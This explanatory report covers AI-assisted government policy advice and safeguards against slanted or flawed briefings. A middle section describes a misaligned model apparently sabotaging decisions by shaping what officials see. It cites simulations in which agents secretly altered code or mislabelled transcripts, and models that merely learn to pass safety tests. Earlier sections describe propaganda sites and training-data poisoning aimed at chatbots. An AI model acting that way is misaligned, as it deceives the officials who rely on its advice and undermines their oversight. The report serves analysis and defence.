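Consult had trouble with campaign replies at first in the benefits consultation. Its F1 scores were 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second round it scored 0.86, an increase the incubator doesn't explain.

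Fake replies are a separate problem. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that 76% of responses to the government's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping came from bots. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the health department flagged 90,835 responses, nearly all of which opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The department excluded them, and the researchers could not check the flagging or identify the sender.

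Every flagged response contained only multiple-choice answers, so a simple script could have submitted them, although headlines attributed them to AI bots. Consult assigns themes only to written answers, so it would not have assigned any to these responses. An LLM could now write thousands of different letters that make the same point, and the Scottish, benefits and transport evaluations don't test how well the tools would handle them.

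Detecting AI-written text would not solve this, because many people use a chatbot to help them express a real complaint. The damage depends on how officials use the results. A thousand generated letters can push a theme to the top if officials treat the number of replies as a vote, but they add no more than a single letter would if officials are looking for new facts and arguments.

### "It does not make any policy decisions"

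DSIT wrote in its transparency record for Consult, "It does not make any policy decisions," and gave this as the reason there is no appeals process. The quoted statement is true in the same narrow sense as DSIT's statement about Redbox, since officials write the consultation report and a minister decides.

Makinson and colleagues, the government's own evaluators, call the ranking of themes "the key driver of policy recommendations". In October 2025 the government announced that Consult had "helped to speed up the government’s decision to abolish Ofwat", the water regulator. Consult drafts the list of public concerns and counts how many people raised each one, so it clearly influences the recommendations, even if a person approves every one.

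People who reply to a consultation have no right to have their view adopted, so the lack of an appeals process matters less than it would for a refused benefit. But they have an interest in whether anyone considered what they wrote. DSIT lists the risk that using AI might conflict with "the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered", and says it is working on this with lawyers. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to the original comments and contest how it represents them. Consult already stores which themes it assigned to each reply, so showing people how it classified their own replies should be technically easy.

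### Savings and current use

The government says Consult could help save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year, which cost £20 million. That looks like an upper limit, because the Incubator for AI's project page, *Consult*, gives £20 million as the estimated cost of the whole process, which the tool could "significantly reduce". For the water review, Consult took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

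The transport department estimates that its own tool could save it £1.5 million to £4 million a year. It assumes that the tool cuts the cost of a medium-sized consultation by 50 to 70%, based on rough estimates of what the work costs now. By December 2025 the tool had analysed about 200,000 responses, most of them about rules for booking driving tests.

Consult has spread more slowly than ministers expected. In May 2025 Peter Kyle said that his department and others in Whitehall would use it "very soon". It has since sorted replies on digital inclusion, water and benefits. But in September 2026 the incubator was testing it on only a small number of live consultations and could not take on new ones. The incubator plans a wider rollout in 2027.

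## Deliberate influence on AI advice

In the cases described so far, nobody has shown that anyone set out to mislead officials through AI. But someone could try, much as tobacco companies paid for reviews of passive smoking. Outsiders could publish material for chatbots to find, or the company that builds or configures a model could slant its answers. A model could also have aims of its own, though this is more speculative. There is good evidence that outsiders are trying to influence chatbots this way, but much less evidence that they succeed.

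### Websites written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspect that the network is meant to influence chatbots more than human readers. They estimate that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, repeats this estimate in a report copied by the AI Incident Database.

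In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the pro-Russian Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 33.55% of their responses and gave no real answer in another 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate a month later. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeating each one to allow for randomness. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one disputed the claim or called it unverified. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged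 a claim as disinformation.

They attribute the citations to "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover, which left the chatbot with little else to cite. All but a few of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites responded to very specific questions, such as ones about particular biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

This explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, because writing about topics that nobody else covers would be a good way for a propagandist to influence chatbots. Lawfare argues that both happen. The distinction also matters less to an official than to a researcher, because policy questions are often obscure too.

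Chatbots also differed widely around the 8% average. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the 416 answers, so it must have cited Pravda sites in almost a third of its answers. The test put questions about Kremlin claims to the public version in April 2025, so the rate is weak evidence of how Copilot performs in ordinary government work. But Copilot is one of the products that replaced Redbox in British departments.

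### Planted text in training data

A developer can block a bad website from a chatbot's searches, but removing text that a model has already learned from is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study from the American think tank Atlantic Council, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

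This growth is rapid, but it started from almost nothing. A single monthly release of Common Crawl has about two billion pages, so even if one release contained all 40,000, they would be one page in 50,000. Developers also filter the archive before they use it.

DFRLab tested whether propaganda had reached a model by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. Llama completed, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The test could not cover most of the Pravda pages because they appeared after Llama's training data ends.

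DFRLab concludes that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Its evidence doesn't support that much confidence. A model that can reproduce an RT article when given its first line won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about the laboratories, and the other operation's failure suggests that getting material into the archive is often not enough to skew responses.

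In the same test, Llama also reproduced a more ordinary kind of publicity. It repeated a paid press release from China's state broadcaster, and the phone numbers and web addresses of companies that had advertised through paid press releases.

Firms now sell influence over AI answers, often under the name "generative engine optimisation". *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024) found that adding quotations, statistics and references to a web page could make it up to 40% more visible in the answers of AI search tools. In 2025 the American firm Clock Tower X disclosed to the US Justice Department that its paid work for Israel's government included websites meant to affect how chatbots frame their answers. The disclosure does not show whether the websites had that effect.

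Commercial influence may be a bigger problem for most departments than Russian propaganda. A trade association that opposes a higher minimum wage can publish dozens of accurate, well-referenced pages about the studies that support its position, and a chatbot that favours such pages will find those studies more often than others.

### Slant from the developer

Estimates of political slant in LLMs depend on how researchers measure it. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 LLMs to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one.

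In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a test that gave AI models pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favour of a policy and one for an argument against it. A model scored well if it helped both sides equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it used Claude to grade the responses.

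A model could do well on Anthropic's test and still seem left-leaning to most Americans. Neither result shows that a developer intended a slant, because models can pick one up from their training text or from the people who rate their answers. Developers have since replaced all these models.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. One person with access could therefore deliberately change what a chatbot told all its users, at least for a few hours. Users noticed because the answers were absurd. An instruction to stress the costs of regulation slightly more would have been much harder to spot.

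There is very little evidence on whether models favour their developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mentions that the company's models tended to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leaders than of rival developers. The report calls this observation anecdotal and says it falls short of a tendency to sabotage. The observation didn't come from a test on policy questions, where such a bias would matter most, for example when an official asks Claude whether governments should license AI developers, including Anthropic.

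### American rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the LLMs that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

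Memo M-26-04 from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told agencies how to apply the order. Unlike most of the laws on automated decisions, the memo covers any LLM an agency buys, however staff use it, including a chatbot that only summarises research for a cabinet secretary. It may not cover a consultant's chatbot, because it exempts AI that contractors use incidentally for administrative work. Deloitte, for example, might have argued that this exemption covered formatting citations.

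Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and Department of Energy (2026) guidance from May tells its buyers that they must enforce both principles. They have to ask each seller for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of political requests, but it doesn't have to. OMB doesn't require a particular test or set a pass mark. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

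The main objection is that nobody agrees on how to test for neutrality. Suppose an official at the US health department asks whether teaching only abstinence prevents teenage pregnancy, and the chatbot answers that the evidence suggests it doesn't. One official might call that answer truth-seeking, and another might report it as ideology. A chatbot that argued equally well for both sides would pass a test with paired requests, but it would mislead users if the evidence mostly supported one side.

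Critics can also point out that the government has its own view of what counts as ideology. The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma, although the budget office left that example out of the principle in the memo. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers that the current administration dislikes.

The disclosure rules are easier to defend, since an agency can use a seller's test results without accepting anyone's definition of neutrality. The rules would have been better if they had required sellers to provide those results. The ban on *intentional* slant is probably the weakest part, because an agency would have to prove the developer's intent, and an unintended slant misleads an official just as much.

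### A model with aims of its own

AI researchers call a model misaligned if it acts on goals that its developers did not intend. Since at least its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic has considered whether such a model could influence a government. The February 2026 report describes "decision sabotage", in which a model serves its own interests by shaping the information that reaches important decision-makers. Apart from the risk inside AI companies, Anthropic thought governments accounted for most of the sabotage risk.

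Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". For governments, it gave three reasons:

| Reason | Strength, according to Anthropic | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude has no consistent aims of this kind | Strong | Tests found none, and swaying a government would take many actions in many settings |
| Governments make limited use of AI | Moderate | They adopt new technology slowly, and AI isn't known for being reliable |
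| Someone would notice | Weak | The model's visible reasoning or odd recommendations would probably give it away |

The second reason gets weaker as more officials use AI. Anthropic acknowledges this by listing as an assumption of its assessment that no major government relies on Claude enough for Claude to strongly influence high-stakes decisions. The surveys of public servants don't show whether this assumption holds, because they mostly count people who use AI at all. Anthropic also admits that it can see little of how governments use its models.

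The third reason is weaker still for summaries, since a reader is unlikely to notice missing studies.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August raised the company's rating for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests. The *Risk Report* also argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use of the models, including use by governments, than from Anthropic's own use.

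METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. This was their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

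The review was fairly quick and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing is less reassuring than Anthropic's because it depends on the model being unable to get away with much, which may not be true of a more capable model. If a model is safe because it lacks harmful aims, a more capable one with the same aims might be safe too. Both organisations were also judging the risk of catastrophe, and a model that persistently biased advice on housing benefit might do real damage that fell far short of that.

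Direct evidence about models' aims comes mostly from artificial tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to affect what happened later. These results show that models can act this way in invented high-stakes situations, but they don't measure how often models would do so in a ministry. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on a safety test is safe or has only learned to pass.

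### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose influence over government even if no AI model pursues that goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it can't ignore them for long. If AI does more of the work people do now, that dependence weakens, and voting alone may not make up for the loss.

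Departments can become dependent on AI without anyone choosing that result, even if each step is sensible and every briefing is accurate. A department uses AI to draft its briefings because the drafts are quicker and often better. It then hires fewer analysts, so fewer people can check the drafts. A department that refuses to use AI falls behind the others. Companies that have replaced their workers with AI add to the pressure, because they have more money for lobbying and less reason to care what those workers think.

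In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) raises a similar worry. He thinks AI's unreliability currently protects against a sudden takeover, but he expects people to make AI reliable, largely by rebuilding human work around it.

One reply is that people would use AI to protect their interests too. A voter, a charity or an opposition politician with a good AI adviser could examine a benefit cut more closely than they can now. Ministers have also long relied on experts whose work they couldn't fully check, and have sometimes overruled or replaced those experts. If AI systems do what their users want, it is unclear why those users would let their influence decline.

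Kulveit and colleagues could answer that individuals often see a harmful trend and still can't stop it, as in an arms race. Ministers were able to replace their experts partly because other people had the same skills. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether governments keep enough people who could do the work without AI. It is a forecast about decades of change across whole societies, so a few years of chatbot use in Whitehall can't confirm or refute it.

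### One document and a hundred

Readers can tell almost nothing from a single slanted summary about whether anyone slanted it deliberately. If a chatbot leaves out most of the studies that support regulating AI, the cause could be planted web pages, a developer's instruction, the wording of the request or chance, and the text would look the same in each case. Asking the chatbot for its reasons helps little, because its explanation may not reflect what caused the omission.

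Many summaries can show a pattern. Suppose an unslanted assistant leans towards its developer's interests half the time by chance, while a slanted one does so 70% of the time. One summary that leans that way multiplies the odds of a slant by only 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4. If 70 out of 100 summaries on separate questions lean that way, the odds multiply by

1.4^70 × 0.6^30 ≈ 3,700,

where 0.6 is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, for each of the 30 summaries that lean the other way. Someone would have to judge each summary against all the evidence on its question, since the evidence may really favour the developer's side.

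Odds as high as 3,700 to 1 would show that the advice is slanted but not why, though comparisons can narrow down the cause. If planted pages cause the slant, it should often shrink when the chatbot answers without searching the web, and the same few sites should keep appearing among its sources. If the developer causes it, rival companies' models probably won't share it, and it may appear suddenly after an update. Testers could also ask about a rule that would hurt the developer and compare the answer with one about an equivalent rule for an unrelated industry.

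The hardest thing to establish would be that a model slanted its advice to serve its own aims. The advice would have to favour the model itself, for instance on whether to replace it or give it more access, and the same slant would have to appear across departments that asked in different ways. Even then, training could have produced the pattern without the model having anything like a plan. The passive smoking reviews also showed a very clear pattern but left similar doubt about motive.

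## Which safeguards carry over to AI-assisted advice

Researchers and governments designed most of their safeguards to address human faults, such as choosing studies to suit a conclusion or hiding who paid for a review. Most still help when an LLM does part of the work, and AI makes some of them less work to apply. Using a second reviewer weakens most as a safeguard, because two AI systems tend to make the same mistakes.

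### Putting the prompts in the protocol

A protocol stops reviewers from changing their method once they have seen the results. Chatbots make that easier to do, because an official can reword a question ten times in ten minutes and keep the answer they like best. Suppose each wording has a one in five chance of producing a summary that favours the minister's plan. If the answers vary independently, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

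1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

AlgorithmWatch supports the advice, given in German federal guidelines and elsewhere, that officials should try several prompts for the same question. This is a good way to check whether an answer depends on the wording. But it also lets officials choose their conclusion faster if they try ten prompts and report only one answer. They should write the prompts down beforehand and report how many of the answers agreed.

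Systematic reviewers already have rules on using AI. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published them in a joint paper, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review, and they should decide on its use while writing the protocol. There is a template for reporting the tool's name, version and purpose, along with evidence that it suits the task.

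The joint position builds on the RAISE principles. According to Thomas and Hair in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a small group posted the first version in 2024, and more than 30 others have since joined as authors. The RAISE checklist also covers whether reviewers have recorded their LLM prompts.

A full protocol takes too long for a two-day briefing, but half a page would cover the question, the places to search, the rules for including studies and the prompts. Writing these down won't help if the question is slanted, because the protocol will preserve the slant.

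### Reviewers who miss the same studies

Reviewers work in pairs because one person overlooks things. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the relevant studies, and a study stays in if either of them keeps it. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the studies. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the share that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means both reviewers miss exactly the same studies. For two runs of one model it might be 0.8, which gives

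0.01 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.2%.

The second reviewer then catches only 18% of the studies that the first one missed, instead of 90%.

The correlation between repeated runs can be even higher. The model in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) missed 8.82% of the relevant studies. When the researchers changed its temperature setting, it gave the same answers on all 8,277 records, so a second run would have caught none of the missed studies.

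Checking one model's advice with another company's model helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked LLMs to pick the better of two answers, where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a smaller, less accurate one was only 0.07.

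In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, and found an average correlation of 0.39 among the models. On three sets of questions, the nine models gave about as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. Human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8, though the comparison favours people because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On one set, the models were wrong on 9% of the questions on which all nine agreed.

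When people screen studies, their errors seem to be much closer to independent. Flemyng and colleagues cite a randomised trial of abstract screening in which single reviewers missed 13% of relevant studies and pairs missed 3%, which implies a correlation of about 0.1 between two reviewers' errors. The trial is also some of the best evidence that any safeguard in this field works.

| Two reviewers who each miss 10% | Correlation of errors | Studies both miss |
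|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a smaller one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two people | About 0.1 | 1.9% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.5, in pairs | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Two runs of one model (assumed) | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| Two runs with identical answers | 1 | 10.0% |

The figures for pairs of different models are only a rough guide, because they come from judging text rather than screening studies. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested screening and found that LLMs generally agreed with each other (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But that score includes the studies they all judged correctly, so it doesn't show how often they made the same mistakes.

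Better models may make the problem worse in one respect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. But shared errors matter less when errors are rare. If a system misses 3% of studies each time it runs, two runs can't both miss more than that 3%, which is a lower rate than a single person achieved in the trial.

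A weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a strong one if its mistakes overlap less with the first reviewer's. If two models each miss 5% of relevant studies and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss about 2.9% of the studies. If the second model instead misses 15%, but the correlation is only 0.07, both will miss about 1.3%. The weaker model would probably also keep more irrelevant papers, which someone would have to read. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests a way to choose such pairs. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least similar patterns in their writing had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs.

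The best second reviewer for a policy briefing is still a person who searches separately, but this takes a long time for a full review. Huotala and colleagues cite an average of 89 seconds per paper, so screening 1,000 abstracts again would take about 25 hours. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as the second reviewer where only one person would otherwise screen. That seems sensible, as long as the person decides before seeing the AI's answers. Otherwise, automation bias could lead them to repeat the AI's errors.

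Asking a second chatbot can also give false reassurance about the policy itself. In April 2025 observers worked out the formula behind President Trump's tariffs and found that several chatbots proposed the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot. But an official who had got it from one chatbot and checked it with another might have taken the match as confirmation, even though the chatbots warned that the formula was simplistic.

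### Declaring interests and AI use

Disclosure rules are meant to reveal who wrote a review and who paid for it. With AI, readers also need to know which judgements the AI made. Under the joint position, reviewers must declare AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies qualify or how strong the evidence is, but generally not AI that helps with spelling or grammar. They must also declare any interest they have in the tool and say who funds it. A minister deciding whether to regulate AI companies would want to know if one of those companies' chatbots had summarised the evidence.

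*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) applies a similar rule to policymaking. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should check AI output against original sources, name someone answerable for each decision, and stay able to do the work without AI. They should also disclose more as the AI's role moves from wording to substance. Fourie and colleagues argue that officials should disclose AI use because people need to understand how a policy came about. They don't consider undisclosed use plagiarism, because the official hasn't taken another person's work.

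Australia's Department of Finance has a similar rule, but with a large exemption. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that staff must disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions on policy or advice, but don't have to disclose routine summarising that a staff member reviews and approves. A summary of research on disability benefits could easily be both routine and influential, and a busy official would probably treat it as routine.

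Australia has also planned new rules for consultants since Deloitte's review of welfare penalties. According to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, new contract clauses will make consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used" and require them to be transparent about using it. In December 2025 the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Removal from the list would probably cost Deloitte far more than its refund of 22% of one fee. Penalties give consultants a reason to check their work, but only if somebody is likely to find the errors.

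There is little evidence on whether people follow such rules. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, a review by Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril for Britain's research funding agency, found limited discussion of how far evaluators disclose their use of AI. Disclosure takes only minutes, but the earlier experiments on funding statements and AI warnings suggest that readers often don't know how to respond to it. AlgorithmWatch similarly asks what readers are supposed to do with labels. A note such as "Copilot found six of these eleven studies, and I have read four of them" would be more useful to a minister than "Written with AI assistance", which gives the minister nothing to act on.

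### Search logs that outsiders can read

The Tamiflu reviewers could not check trials whose data they had never seen. Open data and search logs let outsiders repeat the work, and AI tools can produce the logs automatically. A good log would list the prompts, the papers the tool found, the ones it rejected and the ones it could not open. *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses*, written by Grainger and Singsaas for a Norwegian research institute, advises researchers to archive their screening logs and settings.

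An AI search is harder to repeat exactly. Grainger and Singsaas warn that Elicit's results can vary. Companies also update or withdraw their models. Outsiders can still read the list of papers and notice what is missing, which matters more than getting identical results.

The main drawback of logs is political, because officials who expect their prompts to end up in a newspaper may ask fewer awkward questions or switch to a private account. Departments could reduce this problem by publishing the list of studies with the decision and keeping the prompts available only to auditors and courts. They would need to keep the prompts much longer than Redbox's 30 days.

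### Grading the evidence

Confidence scales such as the IPCC's are meant to stop a guess from looking like a settled finding, but an LLM can use a scale's terms without doing the assessment behind them. In AlgorithmWatch's test with two politicians' offices, the chatbot gave opposite answers and reported "medium" confidence in both.

Policy Atlas is an AI tool from the British foundation Nesta for finding evidence on policies. According to Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, an LLM at first rated each document out of five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell where they came from. An LLM now sorts documents into categories, from systematic reviews at the top to expert opinion at the bottom. Fixed rules then turn the category into a score and deduct points for small samples in causal studies. Users can see the category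 and the LLM's explanation, so they can disagree with either.

This is an improvement, but the score mostly reflects the type of study, not how well the researchers did it. The industry-funded reviews of sugary drinks were systematic reviews, so they would start with the top score. The LLM also reads only the title and abstract, which rarely mention who funded the study. In Nesta's test on 90 documents, the best model chose the right category 76.7% of the time. Nesta acknowledges that one hierarchy doesn't suit every subject. In social care, for example, interviews may matter more than trials.

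### Outside review and reasons

A specialist from outside the department can often spot a missing study or an implausible date from memory, as glacier experts did with the IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Full peer review takes months and may reveal a policy before ministers are ready to announce it. A department could instead send one specialist the list of studies, without the advice, and ask what is missing. This might take an hour and would reveal only the topic, but it works only if the specialist doesn't put the question to the same chatbot.

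A duty to give reasons lets a court or parliament test whether the stated grounds support the decision, as a judge did with the American grants on teenage pregnancy. The duty still applies when AI writes the reasons, but well-written reasons are now weaker evidence that anyone thought the decision through. The LLMs that reconstructed the case for Romanian laws produced plausible reasons even when they missed the real ones.

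Switzerland's national centre for AI says officials "must be able to justify at all times" any decision based on generative AI. A senior official could test this in ten minutes by asking whoever wrote a paper to explain, without notes, why it recommends one option over the others and which study would change their mind.

### What should the human check?

The AI Playbook, the British government's guidance for its staff, requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs". AlgorithmWatch objects that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. It makes the same complaint about German and EU guidance, where oversight is too often "a principle to affirm rather than a practice to specify". An official who skims a summary and approves it has technically complied with such guidance.

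RAISE is more specific than the government's playbook, at least for research reviews, though the government could reply that one playbook can't list the right checks for every use of AI, from benefit letters to traffic forecasts. Thomas and Hair distinguish between verifying an output, which means checking it directly, and validating a tool, which means testing whether it performs well enough on the review in question. Drafted text needs verification, while screening needs validation, presumably because nobody can recheck thousands of rejected papers.

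A tool's score on one topic poorly predicts its score on another. Huotala and colleagues found that scores varied more between reviews than between LLMs, and eight new models scored only slightly better than seven older ones (0.365 compared with 0.347, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) reports that LLMs missed more than half of the relevant papers in 46 of 54 tests from an earlier study.

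Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, list reasons to consider not using a tool, including that it has no published test in a relevant context or that its output can't be audited. A general chatbot would probably lack such a test for most policy questions. Even RAISE doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy, because researchers have not agreed on one.

Nafizah and colleagues conclude that LLMs summarise large documents reliably but are much less reliable at synthesising evidence. The Playbook could therefore include two checks for a short briefing. First, someone other than the author would compare each main claim with its source, which is the check West Midlands Police needed. That person would then spend half an hour looking for studies the briefing lacks, without using the chatbot used to write it.

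### Safeguards against five faults

Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on AI-assisted policy advice, so the ratings below are judgements based mostly on research reviews. "Shared slant" means a bias that affects everyone who uses a model, or that several models have in common.

| Safeguard | Invented source | Missing studies | Overgeneralisation | Framing | Shared slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
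| Protocol that includes the prompts | Little | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| Second run of the same model | Some | Little | Little | Little | None |
| Second person working separately | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
| Declared interests and AI use | Little | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Open data and search logs | Strong | Some | Some | Strong | Little |
| Review by an outside specialist | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
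| Graded confidence | Little | Little | Some | Little | None |
| Duty to give reasons | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little |

None of the safeguards is strong against a shared slant, because they mostly apply to one document at a time.

### Tests that AI makes cheap

Departments can test a chatbot by repeating a request with small changes, which would not work on a human adviser, who would remember the previous question. The simplest test is to change the client's name. Suppose an official asks for the same brief 20 times for a Labour minister and 20 times for a Conservative one. If the chatbot recommends tighter regulation in 16 of the first set and 6 of the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The repeats are necessary because answers can differ even when the request is identical. Officials could also change the order of the options, or ask whether a policy fails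 instead of whether it works.

A chatbot that leaves out the same studies no matter who asks would pass all of these tests. To catch that, a department could take studies from published reviews, sort them by whether they favour a policy, and count how many of each kind the chatbot finds. If it found 9 of 10 favourable studies and 6 of 10 opposing ones, the difference could easily be due to chance, but 45 of 50 and 30 of 50 would almost certainly mean the search was one-sided. The published reviews may also miss studies, so passing this test wouldn't rule out a slant.

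Officials would waste effort if each ran these tests alone. AlgorithmWatch points out that individual review can't detect a skewed answer that many officials receive, so somebody has to compare how they use AI. A central team could test each model when a department adopts it and again after every update, then publish the results.

Departments could test the people who review AI-assisted drafts too. Airports occasionally show their X-ray operators fake images of weapons to see whether they notice. A department could add one false claim to some of its drafts, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove any they miss before the papers go to a minister. If reviewers caught only 5 out of 20, the department would know that their approval gave little assurance that a draft was accurate.
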